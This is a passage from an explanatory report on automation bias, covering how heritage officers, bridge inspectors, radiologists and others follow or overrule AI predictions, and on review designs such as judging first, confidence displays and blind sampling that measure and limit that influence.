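Another experiment tested whether officials defer to software more than to people. 1,345 Dutch civil servants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed it no more closely when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, though they may still have deferred too much to both. In an earlier round, 904 other participants more readily accepted predictions that matched an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare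 benefits, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually alert.

### A heritage officer with a thousand buildings

Suppose a municipal heritage officer has to review a thousand buildings, each with a photograph and a heritage indicator score, and never learns which of her judgements were wrong. None of these studies tested anyone in her position, so we can only infer how their findings apply to her, and some of those inferences are safer than others.

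The reviewer has two of the advantages that the hotline workers had. The task is part of her own job, and if she trained before the scores arrived, she knows how to judge a building without one. It is reasonable to expect her to resist wrong scores better than an online worker would, but we don't know how much better. The evidence on both advantages comes from comparing different groups or studies, and no one has randomly assigned experience of this kind.

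The officer probably has worse access to other evidence than the hotline workers did. They had heard a caller describe the family, whereas she may have only the photograph that the model has already assessed. If she has to request an archive file to challenge a score, she will probably challenge scores less often than if the file were one click away. The annotation experiment supports only the direction of this effect, since its participants typed a number and did not have to find new evidence.

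The officer will also find some errors much more easily than others. A construction year taken from the house next door is like an emissions figure taken from the wrong row, and she can catch it by checking the register. A score of 20 for a plain building that once housed a trade union is closer to the errors that required knowledge of the accounting rules. The experiment's figures of 77% and 31% do not transfer to her, but the first kind of error will probably still be easier for her to catch than the second.

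The evidence conflicts on whether the officer would correct a score that is too low. The hotline workers often did, but the teachers were slower to correct harsh marks when they believed that an AI had given them. The officer may behave more like the teachers, because a hotline worker who hears a worrying call has a reason to doubt a low risk score, while an officer looking at a plain facade has no similar reason. This explanation for the difference between the two studies is a guess, and neither tested it.

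The effect of the officer's caseload is also uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it. Beck and colleagues warn that ten tables may have been too few to show the effects of fatigue. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who tire of searching through images or text may look only at what the AI has highlighted, and that people rely on AI most in middling cases, where the evidence is mixed. An officer short of time can quickly dismiss a wrong score for a medieval church, but the altered wooden house from 1925 takes longer to assess, and she is more likely to follow the score there.

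The effect of lacking feedback has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies compared reviewers who learned the right answers with reviewers who did not. The aircraft participants had five practice rounds in which they found out whether they were right. The officer gets no such feedback, so little in her daily work would correct an opinion of AI that was too high or too low.

A colleague who joins after the scores arrive may be even less able to catch a wrong one. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers who had never done the job without the tool would have caught as many of its errors, but they could not tell from their data. A municipality could have new officers practise on buildings without scores, preferably ones that experienced colleagues have already judged, so that they learn to assess a facade before they see the model's score.

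## Inspecting structures and buildings with AI detection

Inspecting a bridge deck or brick facade involves finding defects and then judging them. AI detection software does much of the finding. It marks possible defects on photographs or in a headset display, and the inspector checks the marks.

### From search to confirmation

Inspectors miss defects even when they work without software. In *Analysis of gaze patterns during facade inspection to understand inspector sense-making processes*, Saleem, Mayne and Napolitano (2023) tracked the eyes of ten people as they assessed damage on real buildings. All ten had some experience of building diagnostics, and they had no time limit. According to The Engineer's *Gaze of building inspectors could inform code for drone inspections*, some of them missed fairly obvious problems while they looked for long periods at small ones such as cracks. Marks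 on the areas they neglected might have helped them.

But marks also shift the inspector's task from searching the whole surface to checking the marked spots. If the software marks a stain as a crack, she can usually see the mistake when she checks it. She will find a crack the software missed, however, only if she also searches the unmarked surface, and the marks make that search seem less necessary. Omission errors therefore matter most here, as they did for the mammogram readers who overlooked unmarked cancers.

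Software can also miss whole kinds of defect. A crack detector doesn't detect concrete that has come loose beneath an intact surface, which inspectors find by tapping. On a listed warehouse, it might mark every crack in the brickwork but not a wall that has begun to bulge.

### A hundred defects

Suppose a structure has 100 defects. AI marks 80 of them, and an inspector working alone would find 70%. Assume she confirms every correct mark and that the unmarked defects are as easy to see as the others.

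defects found = marked defects + unmarked defects × share of these that she finds

| | Found among the 80 marked | Found among the 20 unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| With AI, searching unmarked areas as carefully as before | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| With AI, finding only 20% in unmarked areas | 80 | 4 | 84 |

Even the less careful inspector finds 14 more defects with AI than she would alone, so her report would look better than the previous one. But readers could not tell from it that she had missed ten defects she used to find. If one of those ten is a crack in a main beam, the higher total hardly makes up for missing it.

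The gain also depends on how many defects the AI marks. If the inspector finds only 20% of unmarked defects, the AI has to mark at least 63 of the 100 for the two together to find more than the inspector would alone.

The drop to 20% is invented. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, the share of AI-missed cancers that readers caught fell by nearly half. A similar fall would lower the inspector's detection rate in unmarked areas from 70% to about 38%, and she and the software would find about 88 defects. The assumption that marked and unmarked defects are equally hard to find is probably too optimistic, because software tends to miss faint or badly lit defects, which are hard for people too. If the inspector alone would find 62 of the marked defects and only eight of the unmarked ones, her best total with AI would be 88 instead of 94.

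Reaching that best total saves no time, because she has to search the whole surface as before and also check the marks. If an office buys AI detection to shorten its inspections, its inspectors will therefore probably search less.

Whether inspectors can accept overlooking a defect that the AI missed depends on the consequences. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), an eye-tracking experiment on the inspection of chocolate bars, questions whether anyone should spend much effort on finding the one faulty bar in several hundred that an AI might have missed. This is a fair question for a chocolate factory, but a bridge authority would answer it differently because a missed defect could endanger people.

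The experiment found little sign that people relied too much on the AI. The AI helped when it was right, but this was offset by cases where it was wrong and either hurt or didn't help. The researchers suspect that the AI's low reliability may explain why they saw so little over-reliance, so people might rely more on a better tool.

### Showing only where the cracks might be

Japan requires inspectors to examine road bridges closely, in principle every five years. The bridges are ageing, and experienced inspectors are becoming scarcer. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* (Murata, Koizumi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrow role for AI. The software draws lines over possible cracks in photographs of a concrete bridge deck. The inspector uses the lines to decide where to concentrate, then examines the deck closely, takes measurements and records its condition.

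The software gives neither a crack width nor a condition rating. Murata and colleagues left out width because it depends on where and how someone measures it, and because the authorities treat the inspector's own measurement as official. As a result, the inspector has no width from the software that could anchor her measurement, and no rating of the deck to defer to.

Murata and colleagues expect this design to reduce automation bias. It should help prevent commission errors, but it does much less to prevent omission errors, because the framework is meant to move inspectors away from exhaustive search. An inspector could measure every marked crack correctly and rate the deck on her own judgement, but never look at a corner where the software marked nothing.

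The researchers respond that people also miss cracks during long, repetitive searches, and that false marks are safer than missed cracks. They therefore gave cracks nine times the weight of background when training the model. The strength of this response depends on how rarely the model misses cracks.

The researchers tested the software on six images. It found between 53% and 70% of the crack pixels that experts had labelled, allowing for a displacement of 0.3 millimetres. Its precision, the share of the pixels it marked that were on a labelled crack, ranged from 34% to 74%. The two images with white salt deposits on the concrete had the lowest and third-lowest precision, and the researchers suggest that such deposits are ambiguous even to the experts who label them.

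These figures don't directly measure the share of defects found, because a line that covers 60% of a crack will still draw the inspector's eye to it, unlike a crack with no line. Murata and colleagues looked through the images and judged that the software rarely missed a continuous crack altogether, but they give no count. An inspector would need that count to decide how much of the unmarked deck to search.

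The software may also do worse on structures outside its training images, which came from eight bridges. Murata and colleagues cite work in which crack detectors did well on images like those they were trained on and much worse on others. An inspector can't easily predict when performance will drop. Practising inspectors have not yet tried the framework, but the researchers plan field tests with them.

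### Simulated bridges

In Dalilian and Nembhard's *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (2024), participants inspected a simulated bridge by drone, both with AI assistance that was 80% accurate and without AI. Dalilian's thesis, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (2024), describes the measurements, which included brain activity, eye movements and use of the drone controls.

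Vigilance, the intensity of mental processing, gaze patterns and the efficiency of visual scanning could all influence performance. In each condition, Dalilian and Nembhard identified ways of looking that were associated with a higher chance of missing something important. They argue that designers of inspection procedures need to understand the mental demands of each condition. An inspector who searches well alone may therefore need different training to search well with AI. However, these are only associations, and fatigue might cause a participant both to scan poorly and to miss cracks.

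An inspector who relies fully on a tool's marks can miss many more cracks with one tool than with another, even if both are 80% accurate. Suppose a drone passes 100 sections of concrete, 20 of them cracked. Software that marks nothing classifies the 80 sound sections correctly, but the inspector would miss every crack. Software that marks all 20 cracked sections and 20 sound ones also classifies 80 sections correctly, and the inspector would miss no cracks.

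Dalilian also trained neural networks to recognise from the recorded signals when an inspector was failing to detect a crack. Such a monitor could prompt the inspector to look again, but it could also create a new kind of omission error if inspectors took the absence of a warning to mean that they had missed nothing.

*Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems* (Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which 28 participants looked for faint patches of dots on a virtual bridge during two-minute simulated drone flights. On some flights, the display marked patches with boxes, corner brackets or outlines. The marking was sometimes wrong, and the rates appear to have been 60% hits, 20% false alarms and 20% misses.

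Participants found more patches when the display used boxes or brackets than when it had no marks. They also missed fewer on average, but none of the three kinds of mark made a statistically reliable difference to misses. The researchers counted hits and misses over each whole flight, so the results do not show whether people became worse at finding the patches that the software had left unmarked. Their companion paper, *Drone-based Augmented Reality Platform for Bridge Inspection*, raises the worry that a marked defect may draw attention away from an unmarked one beside it, but leaves this to future work. Inspectors would often face this problem on real walls, because one leak can cause several defects close together.

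In *Immersive Bridge Inspection* (2025), a virtual-reality trial, visual cues and simulated AI prompts cut detection time by 51% and raised accuracy by 38% compared with manual inspection. Like the averages above, these could hide lower accuracy wherever a prompt was missing, as in the example of the hundred defects. Some of the gain may also have come from the display rather than the prompts. Komolafe, Brett and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Augmented Reality on Performance, Task Loading, and Situational Awareness*, found that people inspecting construction work missed fewer items with augmented reality, which overlays information on the user's view, than with paper blueprints.

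### Headsets and real inspectors

Two US states have paid for trials that come closer to ordinary inspection. *Supplemental Data Collection and Processing for Bridge Safety Inspections* (Sarlo, Gabbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Virginia in which 20 students measured cracks on five damaged concrete surfaces. Each student used a tape measure and crack ruler, and also four methods in an augmented-reality headset with different amounts of automation. The researchers compared the results with their own careful measurements.

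| Method in the headset | Error in cracked area | Average extra error in crack width, compared with hand tools |
|---|---|---|
| Student measures without automation | Similar to tape | About 5 mm |
| Student corrects the software's result | Similar to tape | About 5 mm |
| Software adjusts the student's points and sets the width | Similar to tape | About 20 mm |
| Software measures alone | About 0.23 m² too small on average | About 20 mm |

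The order of the methods varied between students. The width errors are exaggerated because some surfaces came from beams that engineers had loaded to failure, with cracks up to three inches wide. The errors also made cracks seem narrower than they were, which is unsafe.

The second row is encouraging. When students could correct the software, most of its error disappeared, and their results were about as good as when they measured in the headset without it. The error remained when students could not change the width the software set.

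But the researchers had shown the students which area to measure, so the students didn't have to find anything. A typical software error was a line that stopped before the crack did, which anyone looking at the crack could see. The result suggests that people will correct a visible error in front of them. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed a crack that the software had missed somewhere else.

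Two practising inspectors also took part, but they skipped the two most automated methods for lack of time. They said the software was accurate when it worked but often failed to detect cracks. Unlike the students, they found the headset more demanding than the tape, probably because they had used tapes for years.

Three other inspectors tried the final version under a bridge in Roanoke. It was dark, their torch lit only part of the crack, and the software identified only that part. An inspector who accepted the result would have recorded too short a crack. The final version also suggests a condition rating based on the measurements, though the inspector makes the final choice. If a measurement is too small, the suggested rating could be too favourable, and the inspector might anchor her own rating to it.

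The software had a different job in the second trial, in New Mexico. In *Bridge Inspection Using Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, Gabbard and Sarlo describe a tool that measures the crack inside an area the inspector selects. Some of the specialists they consulted had expected the software to scan the whole bridge and highlight every defect. They understood the restriction once the researchers showed them how graffiti and loose concrete could cause an unguided detector to mark many false cracks.

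The New Mexico approach reverses the division of labour in the Japanese framework, where software searches first and the inspector measures. Here the inspector searches, so she won't skip an area because the software left it unmarked. The risk is instead in the measurement, which the software makes. The tool is most useful for cracks that are out of reach, because it saves setting up a ladder, but she can't check those measurements with a ruler.

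Professional inspectors tried the tool on a bridge in Socorro in February 2025, after measuring cracks by hand. The visit was meant to collect their opinions on usability, and the team guided them to the cracks. Researchers could have used the two sets of measurements to study how far the software changed the inspectors' judgement, but this was not the aim of the visit.

Neither state's trial included deliberately wrong labels to test whether professional inspectors would accept them. Gabbard and Sarlo, reviewing earlier work on augmented reality, found "virtually no research on real bridges with real inspectors". They list many accuracy tests of software, including a crack detector whose precision fell from 100% at close range to 25% at two metres. The Japanese study also tests the software, not the person using it. None of these three projects shows how often professionals follow a wrong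 mark, or how many defects they overlook where the software has marked nothing.

How a headset displays the marks could also matter. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found more over-reliance when AI advice appeared within the scene than on a flat map. Their participants made spatial decisions but did not inspect anything, so the finding is only a reason to test inspection headsets for the same effect.

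The need for such tests will grow if inspectors move further from the structure, because they would have fewer chances to notice a fatigue crack that the software had missed. Caltrans, California's transport department, describes a project to give several states software that detects damage and displays it in headsets and on tablets. It foresees large savings if drones could take the images and federal rules no longer required an inspector to be within arm's length of steel members whose failure could bring down a bridge. A progress report from the Transportation Pooled Fund, through which states share research costs, describes work on detection algorithms, display methods and data management.

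### Automated property values

Surveyors and valuers also receive predictions about buildings. According to RICS, the professional body for surveyors, letting agents, lenders and online platforms increasingly use AI to score a property's condition from its listing photographs, for example before a lender approves a mortgage. Poor lighting and obstructed views can distort the score, so a house with a rotten roof might score highly if its photographs are flattering.

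An automated value could act as an anchor. Suppose a surveyor would have valued a house at £340,000, but first sees an automated value of £400,000. If she gave the automated value a weight of 0.4, close to the weight that pathologists gave an AI's estimate, she would arrive at £364,000. Valuers may use a different weight, because they can compare recent sales of similar houses. A later sale might not show which value was right, because the automated value could have influenced the price if the buyer and the lender had seen it too.

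Researchers could measure how much an automated value influences surveyors by giving two comparable groups the same file, with an automated value of £300,000 for one group and £400,000 for the other. If the groups' average valuations differed by £40,000, the automated value would have a weight of 0.4. The test would be especially useful for listed houses, which often have few comparable sales, leaving valuers with less evidence to weigh against the automated value.

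## Changing what the reviewer sees and when

A surveyor who writes down a valuation of £340,000 before she sees the software's valuation of £400,000 has a record of her own judgement, even if she then changes her figure. Her firm can introduce this step without improving the software's predictions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance either encourage people to consider the evidence themselves or show them how certain the model is. None of the trials below tested heritage officers.

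### Judging before seeing the prediction

In an independent-first review, reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the prediction, but public authorities usually show the prediction first. In Catalonia, for example, officials see a computer's rating of a prisoner's risk of reoffending and then confirm or change it, so they never have to state a view of their own.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, imitated this arrangement in two online experiments. In the first, 150 people read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated the defendants. Its ratings fit the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own, while the other gave their own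 rating first. The table shows how many chose the right answer in the third case.

| | Own judgement first | AI rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when giving their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

People who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating were right nearly twice as often as those who had. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right on their own, but only 32 were right after they saw the AI's rating. The remaining gap of nine percentage points between the groups could be due to chance.

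Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating outright. Another 67 compromised on "medium", between the rating the evidence supported and the AI's, much as the conservation officer did when she saw a 60 and entered 45.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which had a wrong AI rating. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had already seen it put it at 28. Once both groups could see the AI rating, the order again made no clear difference. 31% of one group and 30% of the other were right on all three cases with a wrong rating.

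These results are a good reason to record the reviewer's first judgement, because the department then still has it if the reviewer later abandons it. They are weaker evidence that the final judgement will be better. Other studies that compared judging before and after seeing a suggested rating also had mixed results. Pesapane and colleagues found that breast radiologists followed a wrong grade about as often when they had graded first as when they had not.

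The most detailed test on professionals is from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 findings were present in each. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight could reveal them only after marking their own findings.

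The radiologists who saw the AI's flags first marked 71% of flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who judged first. With so few participants, this is weak evidence of a small effect. The gap was wider for findings on which radiologists often disagree (73% against 64%) and was close to zero for the rest. It was also wider for findings not critical to the animal's health. Heritage scores are open to dispute and rarely urgent, so the order may matter more for them than it did overall in this study.

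Judging first did not take noticeably longer. The median time per image was 139 seconds for those who judged first and 152 seconds for the others, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Both groups also had to fill in the same form, whereas an officer who now only approves a score would need extra time to work out her own.

### Whether reviewers then ignore good advice

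Someone who has committed to an answer may be unwilling to change it, even when the software is right. The eight radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They rated the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and felt more strongly that it slowed them down. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished judgement takes effort, like returning to a task after an interruption.

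The radiologists lost some accuracy by ignoring the AI, which was right on 94% of the findings. Those who judged before seeing its flags were right on 90%, and those who saw the flags from the start were right on 91%, so changing the order would have recovered little of the loss. Many of the flags were also worth ignoring, since about half marked findings that most of the experts who supplied the reference judgement had not seen.

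Fogliato and colleagues took the findings on which experts usually agree and separated the cases by whether the AI was right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% where the AI was right, and lowered it from 66% to 62% where it was wrong. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they were real, showing the AI's answer first would produce more correct answers whenever the AI was right more than two thirds of the time.

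A heritage department might still prefer independent-first review with software that accurate, because the software's errors are not spread evenly. Several officers working alone will make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out across a town. If they all rely on one model that undervalues wooden houses, they will tend to undervalue those houses too. The radiologists who saw the AI first agreed more with one another (0.55 compared with 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which a manager could easily mistake for better work.

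Judging first may also make people less cautious. When the radiologists found something the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the flags from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who had judged first. Some radiologists never asked for a colleague's opinion, so this difference is uncertain too.

### Making people stop and think

An independent first judgement is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person thinks it through. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three such steps with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a swap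 and explained it:

- One group chose a swap before seeing the suggestion and could then change it.
- A second group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- A third group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and the explanation at once. One of these groups also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low.

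The forcing steps reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, compared with showing everything at once, but people still accepted wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most. Those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, so in a heritage office, the officers who already check carefully might gain more than the ones the department is worried about.

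Reviewers may also take shortcuts when they dislike a step. An officer who resents giving a first rating could type 50 every time to see the prediction. A 30-second wait would add more than eight hours to a review of a thousand buildings, and she might read her email during each wait.

Later research supports the general approach. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

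In a study by Beck and colleagues, however, participants accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant extra typing. A first rating should not have this side effect, because it takes the same effort whether the officer later agrees or disagrees with the model.

### Explanations and what a reviewer can check

Developers often add explanations hoping that users will notice faulty reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. A more recent trial with a language model shows that explanations can improve results without helping people find errors.

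Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not dealers. They saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the cars. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the verdict.

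People followed the model's correct verdicts in 74.6% of cases with an explanation and 69.9% without one. They overruled its wrong verdicts in 37.7% of cases with an explanation and 40.0% without. The difference in overruling could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people catch mistakes. Their accuracy rose because they agreed more often with a model that was usually right. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same change would have lowered their accuracy.

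Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed to expose errors because they described the model's reasoning and added no new evidence about the car. They cite research in which people relied less on wrong answers in particular when the explanation contained an inconsistency. A reader can spot an inconsistency quickly without knowing the right answer.

An explanation for a heritage score could make checking quicker in a similar way. If the model marks a cornice on the photograph and labels it original, the officer can zoom in and perhaps see that it is new, whereas she can only agree or disagree with a claim that the facade has "harmonious historic character". The time saved depends on whether the explanation points her to evidence she can judge herself. It will still point her only to evidence the model used, so she won't learn from it that a plain house was once a union hall.

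Romeo and Conti report that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust when they are highly technical or overly simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

### Showing doubt

A reviewer who knows how likely a prediction is to be wrong can decide how closely to check it. *First Impressions* cites research in which showing people a model's confidence brought their trust closer to the model's actual reliability. Mishra and colleagues likewise note that the methods that have helped people tell good advice from bad gave them information about how reliable the advice was.

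A confidence figure may have little influence beside a more eye-catching signal, though. The veterinary radiologists could see the AI's exact confidence in each finding, as well as a red triangle on those at 60% or above. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share who marked a finding as present jumped as the AI's confidence crossed that line:

| AI's confidence in the finding | Marked as present, AI shown first | Marked as present, own judgement first |
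|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The jump was 28 points in the first group and 15 in the second. The second group rarely changed an answer after seeing the AI, so its jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The triangle's effect would then be about 13 points, even though the confidence figures on either side of the line were almost the same. A heritage screen that labels every score of 50 or more "heritage value" could likewise make a 40 and a 50 look further apart than they are.

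The model's stated confidence also has to be accurate. If it gives 80% confidence for the construction year in each of a hundred cases, about 80 of those years should be right. A department can check this against the register, but it can't check stated confidence in a heritage score the same way.

In planning, Extract could show its uncertainty differently, by displaying outlines from several runs, since its drafts can vary from run to run. The officer could then look most closely where the outlines differ. This would take more computing time but little of the officer's time. It would not help where every run puts the boundary in the same wrong place.

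A general warning requires even less work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three medical-themed experiments in which such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. In Sweden, a warning could be specific, for example that the model tends to give plain wooden buildings low scores. Officers would then know which scores to doubt, but they might raise the scores of all wooden buildings, including those that deserve a low one.

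### Withholding weak predictions

The software could also show nothing when its prediction is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of a thousand records, the experts were equally accurate with and without the predictions when the software was right 70% of the time. Suppose the department can identify 100 records on which the software is right only half the time. The experts would judge 70 of these correctly with the predictions and 80 without them. If the software were right on 90% of the 100 records, withholding its predictions would reduce the number of correct judgements from 90 to 80.

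Withholding some predictions may also affect how people react to those that remain. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants answered each question, read advice written by a language model, and could then change their answer. In one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six questions, and the instructions explained that it advised only when this was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two questions.

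Participants who considered themselves financial experts accepted 53% of this later advice if the AI had sometimes given no advice before, and 38% if it had always given some. The other participants accepted 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the difference among the self-described experts to mental burden, which was lighter when they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views.

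The researchers chose at random which questions came without advice, and all the advice was sound, so the study did not test withholding weak predictions. The comparison group's adviser was also slightly irritating, because on two questions it recommended a different option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. The "experts" were the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, and they may not resemble professionals.

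If heritage officers responded this way, they would probably accept more of the remaining predictions, both right and wrong. An increase from 38% to 53% is a factor of 1.4. If the rate at which officers followed wrong predictions rose by the same factor, the software would have to withhold at least 28% of its wrong predictions to keep the number of followed errors from rising.

The screen must also make clear what a missing prediction means. An officer could read an empty score field as "nothing of interest", much as mammogram readers seem to have done with unmarked tissue. A message such as "not assessed, please judge from the photograph" would make that mistake less likely.

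### Separate features instead of one score

Johansson and colleagues prefer parameters to written answers partly because people can compare parameters with existing registers. This argument applies much better to a feature such as the number of floors than to an overall heritage score, which no register contains. They do not, however, advise against using an overall score.

The Swedish data include errors that a reviewer would catch at once if she saw the features. The model dated the buildings on 812 energy certificates to around the year 1000, but the certificates put only six in that period. The 812 included 135 buildings from the 1970s. A reviewer who saw only an overall score could not tell whether the model had misjudged a building's age.

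Other features are harder to check than they look. The researchers wanted the number of panes in the windows, meaning layers of glass, which affect insulation. In photographs taken from a distance, the model instead counted the small sections between the glazing bars. An officer who saw "6" next to a photograph of a six-section window would probably confirm it, even though 6 was not the number of layers.

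Dividing a score into several smaller verdicts could make matters worse. In the used-car experiment, half the participants saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the extra verdicts agreed with each other. Their agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the model was right.

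| | Overall verdict only | With the two extra verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra verdicts agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Extra verdicts agree: wrong advice overruled | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Extra verdicts conflict: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Extra verdicts conflict: wrong advice overruled | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the extra verdicts agreed, participants found the model more convincing and caught fewer of its errors. When the verdicts conflicted, participants behaved as if they had not seen them. The same model had produced both verdicts, but their agreement looked like confirmation from two sources.

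A heritage screen that gave high marks for "materials", "design" and "rarity" could persuade an officer in the same way, but she can check observations such as "wooden cladding" or "porch altered" against the photograph. These observations may well help her find errors, but the car experiment did not test this kind of observation, and the Swedish researchers did not compare reviewers who saw features with reviewers who saw a score. Checking the 35 or so fields in the Stockholm prompt at five seconds each would take about three minutes per building, so a department would have to choose the few that matter most.

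### One facade record, step by step

A department could combine several of these designs when reviewing a single building. Suppose the record is for a wooden house from 1925, which the model scored 30.

1. The officer opens the record and sees the photographs, the address and the register data. The screen hides the score and everything derived from it. On the Swedish web map, this would include the colour of the building, and a list of records sorted by score would also give the prediction away.
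2. She fills in a short checklist covering the facade material, the windows, the roof, any alterations, and what she knows of the building's history. Each question has a "can't tell" option, so she doesn't have to guess.
3. She rates the building's heritage value at 55 and her confidence at 5 out of 7. The system saves both and does not let her change them later.
4. The screen places the model's features next to her checklist and highlights any differences. The model has noted an altered porch, which she had missed. The screen then shows the score of 30.
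5. She corrects the checklist, enters a final rating of 45 and gives the porch as her reason.

If the system asks for a reason only when a reviewer changes her rating, she might keep it to avoid the extra work, even when the model's advice is good. The system should therefore also ask for a reason when she keeps a rating that differs from the model's by, say, 20 points or more.

A plausible reason for changing a rating doesn't prove that the evidence changed the reviewer's mind, because most old facades support more than one score. If she also corrects a checklist answer, she has probably noticed something new, but if she changes only her rating, seeing the score is the more likely cause.

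After four such reviews, the department might have these invented results:

| Building | First rating | Model's score | Final rating | Weight on advice | Checklist corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden house | 55 | 30 | 45 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Brick school | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.50 | No |
| Rendered shop | 30 | 50 | 30 | 0 | No |
| Former union hall | 70 | 20 | 70 | 0 | No |

The weights average 0.23, but an average treats small and large disagreements alike. The department can also calculate one weight for all the records together:

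combined weight = total movement towards the model / total initial gap

Here the officer moved 20 points out of a possible 115, which gives a combined weight of 0.17. It is lower because she did not move at all on the union hall, where the gap was largest. Half of the 20 points came from the brick school, where she corrected nothing on the checklist, so that is the change to ask her about. Four records are far too few to describe her habits, but a few hundred would show whether she moves more on some types of building or when she is less confident.

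On a second look, an officer would move her scores some of the way towards the model's predictions even without seeing them. To measure this, the system could hide the prediction on a randomly chosen fifth of the records and ask her to look again. If she moves 5% of the way towards the predictions on those records and 35% of the way when she can see them, seeing the predictions accounts for about 30 of the 35 percentage points.

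The department could also test whether judging first reduces the model's influence on the final ratings. It would show the score from the start on another random set of records, then compare how far the final ratings lie from the model's scores in the two sets. If there is no difference, which experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest is possible, the protocol still measures the model's influence but does not reduce it. Either way, the department would still need a blind check to show whether the changes were improvements.

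At four minutes a record, a thousand buildings would take 67 hours, most of the two weeks the officer in the earlier example had for the whole job. She would have little time left to visit an archive. The department might therefore use the full protocol only for buildings where a wrong rating would do the most damage, such as those whose owners have applied to replace the windows.

The first ratings may also become less independent over time. An officer who has seen hundreds of scores can learn which kinds of buildings the model rates highly and start to rate them the same way before she sees its score. Her weight on advice would then fall, and she would appear to rely on the model less. To detect this, the department can have her rate a few comparable sets of buildings over the year and check whether her first ratings move closer to the model's scores.

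## Blind checks, second reviewers and the duties that require them

A department can use saved first ratings to work out how far the model changed its officers' judgements, but not whether the final ratings are good or how many buildings the officers and the model both undervalued. To find that out, someone has to compare finished records with judgements made without the software.

### Sampling on both sides of the cut-off

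Suppose an expert carries out a blind check on n buildings drawn at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 buildings the bound is 5.8%, and for 300 it is 1.0%.

The bound covers only the group she sampled. Even if the fifty buildings at the Swedish workshop had been a random and blind sample, they would have bounded the error rate only among buildings the model had picked out. Low-scoring buildings need a separate, larger sample. If the model has missed heritage value in 2% of them, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no missed buildings, while a sample of 300 has only about a 1 in 400 chance.

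A miss rate of 2% sounds harmless, but most buildings score low. Here are invented results for a municipality with 10,000 buildings:

| | At or above the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 500 | 9,500 |
| Checked blind | 50 | 300 |
| Found to have heritage value | 45 | 6 |
| Estimated total with heritage value | 450 | 190 |

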